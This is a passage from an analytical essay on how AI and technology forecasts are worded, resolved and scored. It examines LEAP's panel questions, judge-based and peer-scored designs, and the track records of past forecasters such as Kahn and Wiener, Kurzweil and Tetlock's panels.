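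Amodei gave no probability, but Redwood Research takes "three to six months" to imply a median of about 4.5 months and a chance of about 65% within six. Redwood expected a reasonable version of the milestone to take 9 to 15 months, two to three times as long as that median. On the company-only reading, the forecast was too fast, but much closer than "90% of all the code" suggests.

### Overrated forecasters and cautious probabilities

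Vagueness helps a forecaster's reputation most when the forecast states no probability and no agreed judge scores it. The audience assumes the strict reading when the forecast is made but accepts the loose one when it falls due. If ten predictions like the one about cheap hydrogen each have a 10% chance of coming true on the strict reading and 60% on the loose one, then on average one comes true strictly and six loosely. Forecasters who score their own predictions, as the inventor Ray Kurzweil has done, can choose to count six.

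Critics can also choose how to interpret a vague forecast. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists grew. That is a fair test of the advice about training, but it doesn't show whether software became better than radiologists at reading scans.

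The effect is different for forecasters who must give a number and expect someone else to settle the question. A forecaster who thinks a milestone has a 5% chance on one reading and 95% on another, and has no idea which the judge will apply, should answer 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the subject might give the same answer. Such answers can be well calibrated if the forecaster correctly predicts how the judge will read the question, but they do a poor job of separating the milestones that will be judged to have happened from those that won't. So if every probability on a list of loosely worded 2030 milestones falls between 30% and 70%, the forecasters may still have strong and well-informed views.

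A forecast averaged over different readings of a question lies between the probabilities for those readings, so it isn't always near 50%. A person who gives 1% on the strict reading and 20% on the loose one, and considers the two readings equally likely, answers 10.5%. For very unlikely events, a small risk of an odd ruling can account for most of the forecast. If a milestone has a 0.5% chance of happening and there is a 3% chance that the judge will say yes by mistake, the forecast should be about 3.5%.

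### Precision against relevance

Precise criteria remove these problems, but a question can then resolve yes without the change that people wanted to know about. Amodei came close to conceding this about code in Patel's early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that the 90% forecast had come true "at least at some places", but called it "a very weak criterion". People had taken the forecast to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. Amodei described a series of milestones: AI writes 90% of the lines of code, then all of them, then does 90% of an engineer's present tasks, then all of those tasks, and finally demand for engineers falls by 90%. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, could already be said to write all software.

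A forecast question about merged lines of code would be easy to resolve, but it would leave open how much AI raises engineers' productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the real gain. In a March poll, its research staff put their output at about four times what it would be without AI, and the company suspects that this is also too high. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI really wrote 90% of the code, engineers' productivity would less than double, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code that is worth very little.

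Questions based on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, also become outdated quickly. Anthropic notes that models went from low single digits to near the maximum in two years on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research, models went from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. Sarma and colleagues warn that test questions also leak into training data, so a high score can overstate ability. Scores can also understate ability, because many benchmarks contain faulty questions or wrong answers that keep even an excellent model below 100%. A question that requires a score of 99% by 2030 might resolve no because of mistakes in the answer key.

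Benchmarks can also change while a question is open. In LEAP's eighth wave, experts forecast the METR time horizon at 80% reliability, the length of software task that an AI completes four times out of five. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to Anthropic, METR described the same model as near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. New tasks could give an old model a different score, so a question about 2030 has to specify which version of the test counts.

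Hydrogen questions can have the same problem. One plant beside an unusually cheap source of hydroelectric power might make hydrogen for less than $2 for twelve months while steelmakers everywhere else pay $5. For AGI, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gives a 76% chance that the system that settles the Metaculus question will not be general enough for the market's creator to call it AGI. The worry is reasonable, but the figure is weak evidence because only seven people have traded on the market and its outcome depends on what one person is willing to call AGI.

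Precise criteria are useful because people can't learn from a forecast they can't score. They also make changes in opinion easier to interpret. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Since users were answering the same written question, most of that move presumably reflects new views about AI. With a vague question, the move could have come from a change in what people mean by AGI.

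People who have to make decisions argue for putting relevance ahead of precision. Muehlhauser admits that most of the forecasts his colleagues make about their own grants are imprecise, because the factors that matter most are close to impossible to state precisely, or would take far too much work. As a result, they learn less from the results. A minister planning retraining for programmers would still rather have a rough forecast of demand for programmers than an excellent forecast of the share of Python functions that AI writes.

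Precision matters more when there are many forecasts to score and the dates are close, while relevance matters more when one large decision depends on the answer. A forecaster can keep both by forecasting a precise event and then estimating how likely the broader outcome is with and without it. Suppose an analyst gives a 60% chance that one plant will produce hydrogen below $2 by 2030. The analyst also gives a low typical price a 50% chance if that happens and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability of a low typical price is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 5% = 32%. Anyone can score the 60% after 2030, and a critic can dispute either of the other two numbers directly.

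An organizer can also replace one vague question with several precise ones, about a single plant, the average price and the share of steel made with hydrogen. E and F would then give the same answers, and by 2030 the results would show how far steelmaking had changed, whatever anyone means by "cheap". This works less well for AGI, because people disagree even about what to measure. For AGI, LEAP keeps the broad concept and lets its panel vote on whether such a system exists.

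## Questions settled by a judge or a panel

Broad milestones such as AGI or "rapid AI progress" cover so many abilities that any one benchmark would miss most of them. Other milestones are easy to measure but too distant for a reward to motivate anyone. In these cases, an organizer can use people's opinions in place of the outcome, either by waiting for a judge or panel to rule or by paying forecasters now for predicting what others will say.

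The organizer can also leave a question unscored. In the first LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of inventions ranging from a leading brand of windshield wipers to the wheel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the institute told panelists it would never resolve the question because the answer is subjective. Instead, the institute offered ten $200 prizes for thoughtful explanations.

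### A named judge

For one XPT question, the organizers chose the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for writing about superintelligent machines, as the judge. Participants gave the probability that he would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports answers of 1% from superforecasters and 9% from experts.

A question settled by a judge takes little drafting. The organizer picks a well-informed person, forecasters predict what that person will say by a set date, and the organizer then checks whether the person has said it. The judge's opinion replaces detailed criteria, but forecasters have to predict the judge as well as the technology. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of existing by 2030. They think there is a 60% chance that Bostrom, as the judge, would affirm in time that AGI exists if it did, and a 2% chance if it didn't. Their forecast should be 0.1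 × 60% + 0.9 × 2%, or about 8%.

The answers still put an upper limit on the probability that forecasters gave AGI itself. If they thought Bostrom had at least a 50% chance of recognizing AGI in time, a superforecaster who answered 1% gave AGI at most a 2% chance, and an expert who answered 9% gave it at most 18%.

The design depends on the judge being available, attentive and consistent for years. A judge may die, lose interest, adopt a stricter definition or make an ambiguous statement. A judge with a public reputation may also hesitate to announce something so dramatic before others do, which would delay a yes. Naming a substitute in advance solves only the problem of the judge's absence.

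### A future panel vote

A panel depends less on one person's health and habits. The organizer writes the options and the voting rule, collects forecasts of the vote, holds the vote on the set date and scores the forecasts against the result. In LEAP, for example, panelists will give their best estimate of a quantity on the question's date if no data exist for it. For a question about whether AI has substantially helped to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, five mathematicians in the relevant field will judge how much the AI contributed.

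This assumes that a comparable panel will still exist and that its members will vote honestly on what has happened, neither of which is certain. The number of people completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but by only 4% between the second and third. If the panel changes too much by 2030, the institute plans to recruit a new one with the same mix of 40% computer scientists, 35% policy experts, 15% people from industry and 10% economists.

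The experts who vote on the outcome may also have forecast it. A panelist who predicted in 2025 that many colleagues would see rapid progress can slightly improve their own score by voting "rapid" in 2030. With 339 experts on the panel, one vote moves the result by only 0.3 percentage points, so attachment to an old opinion is probably a bigger source of bias than the prize money. Panelists' standards can also shift as they get used to technology they use every day. The institute guards against this by tying many of its descriptions to the standards of 2025.

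Under the majority rule in LEAP's AGI question, 49% and 51% of votes in favor give opposite results. Asking experts to forecast the share of votes avoids this abrupt change, but a share is harder to interpret.

Summaries tend to omit that a panel settles the question. The Forecasting Research Institute presented the 2050 median in a heading as the date by which experts expect AGI, but the panelists had forecast when a majority of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists. If they expected their colleagues to take three years to accept the evidence, their date for AGI itself would be three years earlier.

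### Paying forecasters for predicting each other

Waiting for a vote doesn't help with a question about 2100, or with one that can never resolve, such as how many people would have died under a policy that no government adopted. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score forecasters against each other immediately.

Ezra Karger and co-authors proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021. The organizer divides skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and asks both the same question, such as how likely fusion is to supply a tenth of the world's electricity by 2100. Each forecaster earns more the closer their answer is to the other group's median. Members of each group know only that the other is skilled, has seen much the same evidence and faces the same task, so their best guess at its median should be their own best estimate of the probability.

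That argument works only if the truth is the most obvious target for both groups. They could just as easily aim for a round number such as 50%, or a figure from a famous survey. The scheme also penalizes anyone who knows something the others don't. If an engineer has private evidence that fusion has only a 5% chance, but expects the other group's median to be 30%, the engineer earns most by answering 30%.

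According to the LEAP report, the 2021 work found that combined expert estimates of a similar kind were accurate in hindsight. This is encouraging, but the scheme is most useful for questions whose outcomes do not become known, and researchers cannot check the estimates for those questions.

In proxy scoring, which Jens Witkowski and co-authors proposed in 2017, the organizer scores each forecast against a stand-in for the outcome. The stand-in, or proxy, could be the average of everyone else's forecasts, perhaps adjusted towards 0% or 100%. With a squared penalty, a forecaster who reports p and is scored against a proxy z expects to lose

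(p − m)² + variance of z,

where m is the value they expect z to have on average. The best report is therefore p = m. This is also the honest report if the forecaster expects the proxy to be right on average, even if it is often somewhat too high or too low. The engineer doesn't expect that, and would lose an extra (0.05 − 0.30)², or 0.0625, by reporting 5%.

A good proxy can have an advantage over the real outcome because an average of many forecasts depends less on luck than a single yes or no, which depends on it heavily. Witkowski and co-authors tested their method on data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and found it competitive with ordinary proper scoring when there were few questions.

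Siddarth Srinivasan, Karger and Yiling Chen described self-resolving markets in 2023. Forecasters enter one at a time and see all the earlier forecasts. After each entry, a random draw decides whether the market closes. When it does, the organizer pays the last few forecasters regardless of accuracy and everyone else by how well their forecasts match the final one. The idea is that the last forecaster has seen the most information, so the final forecast is the best available substitute for the outcome.

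Honest reporting is an equilibrium in this market, meaning nobody gains by lying if they believe everyone else is honest. But if forecasters expect later participants to report the fashionable view, they have a financial reason to report it too. The person who turns out to be last also has no financial reason to think hard.

None of the three schemes can detect an error that everyone shares. If the whole field is far too optimistic about fusion, its members will predict each other well and still be rewarded. The institute named reciprocal scoring and a related method, choice matching, as possibilities for LEAP, but had not chosen between such methods when it published its first results in November 2025.

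### What 23% for "rapid" meant

The best-documented problem with a panel question comes from the same publication. In the summer of 2025, the institute gave panelists descriptions of three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. Each description covered what AI could do reliably for no more than a human professional would cost, whether or not anyone was using it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
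|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Science | Literature reviews and data analysis | Rapid improvements to existing technologies | Years of research in days, weeks or months |
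| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

In December 2030, the institute will ask its panel which description fits best. In 2025, it asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each one. The experts' average answers were 28% for "slow" and 23% for "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

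The first version of the report presented these shares as probabilities. According to it, the average expert believed there was a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. A footnote described the question in yet another way, as one about the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and titotal, a pseudonymous writer there, explained it in a December 2025 post.

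As titotal points out, the probability of rapid progress, the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will choose it are different numbers. Take someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They think the panel will choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. Their probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is

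0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 20.7% + 15.4% ≈ 36%.

Even if the panel errs only 10% of the time in either direction, the result is 28%, still above 23%.

Forecasting the share of votes works in much the same way. In titotal's example, 49 of the panel's 57 members would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and 13 would if it weren't. LEAP scores these forecasts by squared error, so the best answer is the average weighted by the probability of each case, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people (37% of the panel). The post gives 20 people, or 35%, which would fit 11 votes rather than 13 if progress weren't rapid. If LEAP scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 13 people, or 23%, because that result is more likely.

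Working backwards from the published 23% shows how little we can infer from it about forecasters' beliefs. Each row below gives the belief that would lead a careful forecaster to predict a 23% share.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

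So the error can go in either direction. If a panel is slow to recognize rapid progress, the predicted share understates the forecaster's belief. A panelist could also be certain that the vote will split 28%, 49% and 23%. Their answers would match the published averages, but they would see no chance of "rapid" coming first.

Probably few panelists did this arithmetic. The question was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what to forecast. One superforecaster, David Mathers, said on the forum that he had misread it. The institute dropped a different question, about AI in schools, because forecasters had interpreted it in opposing ways. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure what the answers to the scenario question mean. That seems right, although the 23% is still evidence that most panelists didn't think rapid progress was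 the most likely outcome.

### The correction and the defence

The institute corrected the three passages in the report that referred to the question. The main one now states that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to say AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Comments under the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), record the change, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) used the corrected wording in a summary that December.

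The institute defended the question. It wants to measure its panelists' accuracy, and since people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, a vote gives it a result to score their forecasts against. That is a good reason to ask panelists about the vote, but not to report their answers as beliefs about AI.

Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that the panel as a whole deserves more trust than any one member. He imagined a panelist, Bob, who will say "rapid" whatever happens. Bob's own opinion is useless, but his prediction of what his colleagues will say might be informative, and researchers can reward him for getting it right. titotal replied that a single question can't separate what forecasters believe about progress from what they believe about the panel's judgment. Someone who gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress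 has a 50% chance and the panel will judge it correctly, or that the panel will choose at random.

The institute could have relied on the group's judgement more simply by asking each expert directly for a probability and averaging the answers. Bob's answer would have counted for very little in that average. A commenter on titotal's post raised another possible benefit of asking about colleagues. People, perhaps including staff at AI companies, may be more candid when predicting what others will say than when stating an unpopular view as their own.

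Last, Karger argued that the mistake hardly affected the report, whose five main findings each had several kinds of evidence behind them. titotal accepted this, but noted that only a handful of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in general, and that the institute had cited this result twice in its announcement. A reader who wanted one number for the pace of AI progress by 2030 would probably have picked this one.

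### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard's main complaint was that the "slow" scenario already describes a great deal of progress. Bouchard gives AI a chance of well under 0.1% of reaching that level by the end of 2030. The household robots are the clearest example. In a comment on titotal's post, Bouchard noted that the Metaculus median for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032, and that an optimistic analyst at Morgan Stanley expected humanoid robots for chores in about 2035. If the least ambitious option is that demanding, panelists may take it as a minimum and adjust their expectations upwards.

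One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the *best match*, so "slow" also covers any world with less progress than the scenario describes. The researchers had not designed the question to explore extreme outcomes, and other survey questions covered a wider range. They had also tested a version that described current AI abilities, but were wary of making the survey longer. The author added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that AI had already reached the "slow" scenario.

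Both complaints are understandable, because the scenario combines tasks of such different difficulty that it can seem modest to someone thinking about software and far-fetched to someone thinking about dishwashers. The "best match" rule gives every panelist an option to choose, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions influenced their answers. To find out, the institute could give a random half of the panel an extra scenario with almost no progress. If the share predicted for "rapid" were much lower in that half, the original options had probably been pulling answers upwards.

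### Asking about AI and the panel separately

titotal proposed replacing the question with three:

- What is the chance that progress will be slow, moderate or rapid?
- What is the chance that each of these will be the panel's most common answer?
- If progress is rapid in your own view, what percentage of the panel will agree? (The same for slow and moderate.)

The first would give readers the number they thought they were getting. Nobody could score it, but the institute already accepts that limitation for its question about AI's impact by 2040. The second is easy to score once the panel has voted. Putting the two side by side would also make them much harder to confuse.

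The third is less practical. It depends on what each forecaster believes in 2030, so the institute would have to ask them again, and some will have left the panel. Those who remain could choose whichever view makes their old forecast look best. It also doesn't specify how the dissenters would vote. If 70% of the panel would agree that progress was moderate, the other 30% might all say "slow" or all say "rapid", which changes the expected vote for "rapid". Covering every case would take nine numbers, too many for a question that is already so long. titotal suggests dropping the second or the third if the set proves too complicated, and dropping the third makes more sense.

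From October 2025 to February 2026, some of the institute's researchers and others used the second question in a separate survey, asking economists and AI experts for the probability that each scenario would be a 2030 panel's most common choice. They reminded respondents to allow for disagreement among the panelists as well as uncertainty about AI. The median answer for "rapid" was 10%. LEAP's experts answered a shortened version of that survey in February 2026, and their median for "rapid" was 20%, the same as in 2025.

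If the shortened version kept the new wording, switching from a share of votes to a probability did not visibly change LEAP's median. Views of AI may have changed in the meantime and hidden the effect. Or many panelists may have been giving their own probability of rapid progress both times, as titotal suspected. Adding titotal's first question would help distinguish these explanations, because those panelists would give the same number again.

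## How technology forecasts made before 2020 turned out

Nobody can score LEAP's longer-range forecasts until its panel votes in December 2030. To measure accuracy over ten years or more, researchers have counted how many predictions in old books, government reports and magazine articles came true. The success rates they found range from 14% to about 80%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted as a success.

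### Six collections of old forecasts

The best-known list dates from 1967, when the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how a panel graded them. According to *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the eight judges used a five-point scale, on which 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had, and 3 "not yet". A forecast passed if its average grade was 2 or better. This was a strict standard, because a forecast with seven 2s and one 3 averages 2.125 and fails. About 45% of the forecasts passed. Those about cheap worldwide communication and business computers did best, while those about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives did worst.

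Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A 1990 forecast for 2000 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. In a later study for Muehlhauser's employer, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), co-author Mullins applied the same rule to longer-range forecasts. The study took 761 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology. The evidence was good enough to check 435 of them, and 152 of those succeeded.

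In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 statements from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. The statements came from five sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average grade was 0.76.

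The other two checks covered Delphi panels in health care. In 1981, one panel predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and nine others would not. Kott and Perconti report that Parente and Anderson-Parente found 13 of the 18 predictions correct in 2011. Guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about 5% of the time. Finley and Parente (2019), in *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, checked 31 forecasts that 50 professionals had made in 1987 and found about 80% correct.

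| Graded by | Horizon | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 33 years | Average grade of 2 or better from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 years | Event within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 years or more | The same | 14% |
| Mullins | 10 years or more | The same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 years | A working system exists somewhere by 2020 | 76% (average score) |
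| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 30 years | Right about whether it would happen | 72% |
| Finley and Parente | 30 years | Right about whether it would happen | About 80% |

### Why 14% and 76% aren't comparable

Kott and Perconti's 76% and the 14% that Fye and colleagues found at long horizons measure different things, although Kott and Perconti contrast them. Suppose someone in 1980 predicted a technology for 2000 and it arrived in 1990. The forecast would pass a test like Kott and Perconti's because the technology existed by 2000, but it would fail under the 30% rule because the technology arrived four years before the window opened.

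Kott and Perconti's standard was also fairly lenient. A technology passed if any country had built and successfully tested it, put it on sale, or used it even experimentally. They excluded statements too vague to judge, and the judges' own employer does research in the fields they graded. Some of the statements contradict each other. One author predicted that laser weapons would not be available on ground vehicles or aircraft, while two others expected an airborne laser that could shoot down another aircraft. One forecast in such a pair is likely to score well whatever happens, so the 0.76 isn't any single forecaster's record.

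The 30% rule can give a poor score to a forecaster with sound judgement. Suppose a forecaster gives a median wait of 20 years for a technology, with an 80% range from 8 to 49 years, and these probabilities are exactly right. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve, the technology has only a 34% chance of arriving between years 14 and 26, which is close to Mullins's 35%. Forecasters who had a similarly wide range in mind but published only one date would therefore have scored about as well as those in the sample.

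### Field, method and horizon

Forecasts about computing and information did best in three of these studies. Albright found about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication correct, and 50% or fewer in each of eight other fields. In Kott and Perconti's list, 36 of 38 forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems received at least half marks, compared with 30 of 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies did better than others.

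Albright's explanation, as Kott and Perconti quote it, is that the falling cost and rising power of computers were already visible in 1967, so forecasters had a reliable trend to follow. Another possible explanation is that nearly every forecast on such lists says something will arrive, so a field that advances quickly will produce many correct forecasts even if its forecasters have no special insight. The result from Fye and colleagues is harder to explain this way, because they also count a forecast as wrong if the technology arrives much earlier than predicted. Both explanations are probably partly right.

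In Mullins's sample, forecasts that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, and forecasts from expert judgement 16%. This gap could easily reflect differences in subject or author rather than method, because the forecasts came from so few documents. Almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study. The trend forecasts came from three documents, with success rates from 20% for a United Nations report on agriculture to 68% for a NASA report on space.

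Mullins's data don't show that expert judgement beat random guessing, although the study also concludes that every method did. The study puts the success rate of random guessing at 21%. With outliers removed, 10 of 58 expert forecasts (17%) succeeded, and the statistical test showed only that this wasn't significantly worse than guessing. Muehlhauser doesn't find the guessing baseline convincing.

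On horizon, the studies disagree. Fye and colleagues found that longer forecasts were less accurate, and Kott and Perconti put the fall at 38% to 14%. Mullins found almost no difference, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The flat result doesn't mean that forecasters can date an event 25 years away as precisely as one ten years away, because the rule allows an error of seven and a half years in the first case and three in the second. Success rates could stay level while the typical error more than doubled. (Mullins saw no clear growth in the errors themselves, but could measure them only for events that had happened.)

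### How sure Kahn and Wiener were

A success rate of 45% doesn't show whether forecasters were overconfident unless they also said how sure they were. Most of the old documents don't include this, and preparing them for grading can remove any hints of it. Kott and Perconti, for example, turned statements like "it is possible, if research succeeds" into assertions that the technology would be available by 2020. They note that one of the forecasters had discussed the uncertainties at length.

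Kahn and Wiener are a partial exception. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion arguing a "great likelihood" for each of the 100 innovations, and that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of these estimates. They may have meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought most of them likely, at perhaps 65% to 90% each.

Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because the book has a second list, of 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, they must have given each of the 100 innovations a probability above 83%, but only about 45 arrived. They were overconfident on the milder reading too, though by much less.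 They said their book wasn't an attempt to predict the future, but it is hard to read a list of "very likely" innovations as anything but predictions.

Kahn and Wiener were highly confident in all 100 forecasts, so the 45% success rate doesn't show whether they expected too much progress or were just too sure. Grades for their 25 less likely possibilities would help. If about 45% of those had arrived too, Kahn and Wiener would have shown little ability to tell likely developments from less likely ones.

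### Political forecasts 25 years ahead

In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, expert accuracy fell toward chance as forecasts looked further ahead. People often cite the study as evidence that accuracy falls all the way to chance at about five years, which it did not show. Tetlock's 2005 book compared forecasts one or two years ahead with others that mostly looked three to five years ahead, and accuracy fell by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from hearing the popular claim. Very few ten-year forecasts had come due by then, and no 25-year ones. Tetlock encouraged this misreading by saying there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years out, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit.

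*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also forecast changes to national borders. About a third of the forecasters in each year specialised in nuclear weapons.

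In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, Tetlock and his co-authors measured discrimination as the chance that, between a randomly chosen case that happened and one that didn't, the forecasts gave the higher probability to the one that happened. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
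| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | About 0.86 | About 0.75 |

Even at 25 years, all of these scores are much better than chance. The specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, which all went on to declare nuclear weapons, average probabilities of 71% to 75%. They gave Japan and South Korea 5%. Their largest errors were Iran at 52% and Iraq at 37%. Across all horizons, their average Brier score was 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for non-specialists. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that the two topics differ because a country needs a definable set of conditions to build a bomb, while borders change for many local reasons.

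The samples are small, and three countries account for every nuclear "yes". Tetlock and colleagues picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they think most of the questions were easy. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and used a scale that made them enter any probability below 10% as either 0% or 10%. So the results refute the claim that 25-year forecasts are always worthless, but they don't show how good such forecasts usually are.

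Only part of this applies to technology forecasting. A specialist in 1988 predicting which countries would build a nuclear bomb could study how earlier countries had done it. The nearest equivalent in technology is a question about which countries will have a large green hydrogen plant by 2050. A milestone like AGI has no earlier cases, and AI changes much faster than the list of nuclear powers. The finding that probably transfers best is that a forecast's subject matters at least as much as its time horizon, and that expertise helps on some subjects but not on others.

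Most forecasters in the study who started at 10% or more raised their later probabilities by less than a constant risk implies, an error that seems likely to affect technology forecasts too. If a risk is constant, a 20% chance within 5 years implies 36% within 10 years and 67% within 25, because 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. Someone who makes the same error with a technology could give a reasonable figure for 2030 and one that is much too low for 2050.

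### Kurzweil's 86%

The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 147 of his own predictions and counted 127 of them, or 86%, as correct. The 127 include 12 that he called "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. Without those 12, his figure would be 78%.

Independent graders have been much harsher. *Assessing Kurzweil* compares several gradings of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. The least favourable group of graders judged 30% true and 57% false, and left the rest undecided. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* quotes a summary that describes the 2009 results as about evenly divided between right and wrong. Another reviewer, going through Wikipedia's list of his predictions, accepted just 7% as correct.

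Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019 did worse. The organizer divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers graded them. Slashdot reports that the volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide on 10%.

These categories show roughly how much the score depends on how the predictions are interpreted. A strict grader who accepts only the "true" statements gets 12%, while a generous one who accepts everything except the "false" ones gets 48%. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers to follow their intuition if the wording was ambiguous. In its example, a prediction of a major pandemic "in 2018" should count as false or weakly false, but "around 2018" would make it true or weakly true. A commenter on the 2009 results pointed out that sentences like "X is Y" are also ambiguous, because they could mean always, usually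 or at least once.

Loose wording can't account for all the differences in grading, though. One prediction for 2019, that simulated touch all over the body would be "widely available and fully convincing", was wrong on any reasonable reading. For the 2009 predictions, independent gradings range from 30% to around half correct, while Kurzweil's own figure is 86%. If the spread of about 20 points among outside graders is a fair measure of the effect of wording, then wording explains a little over a third of the gap between 30% and 86%. The rest presumably comes from Kurzweil grading his own predictions and from the use of different lists.

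*Assessing Kurzweil* still calls him an acceptable forecaster, though very poor at assessing his own record. Many of his predictions were specific claims about the distant future that a random guess would almost never get right, so getting 30% right is better than it sounds. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to grade old predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and concluded in 2022 that the record of futurists seemed fine. The essay *Futurism's Track Record* gives its author's impression that futurists have been far better than educated opinion at predicting what will become possible, but often too optimistic about when.

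That distinction explains why some of the verdicts conflict. A critic and an admirer may agree on all the facts, yet the critic marks a prediction wrong because the technology came ten years late, and the admirer marks it right because the technology eventually came. The critic's standard is the one that applies to a question about 2030.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI (roughly what people now call AGI) would arrive. They gave theoretical reasons to expect such predictions to be poor, and found that the experts' dates contradicted each other.

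If experts name dates spread over many decades, most of the dates must be wrong, but whether the experts were unreasonable depends on what they meant by them. Someone with a median of 2030 and someone with a median of 2060 can both think 2045 quite possible, so a single arrival date won't prove either of them unreasonable. The spread does show that the field had no shared method that led to similar answers, so a reader who consulted only one expert would have learned mostly about that expert's views.

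The paper also compared groups of predictors, and people often cite it as evidence that AI experts forecast no better than amateurs. Grace (2016) reported an error in the paper, so that comparison is a poor basis for dismissing expert forecasts.

### Early or late

Studies by Mullins and by Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late. Forecasters may still have been too optimistic, because an error in years can be calculated only for events that have happened. In Mullins's main sample, 236 of the 423 forecast events had occurred. The calculation leaves out the other 187, as well as 12 forecasts that Mullins removed as outliers because they missed by more than 23 years.

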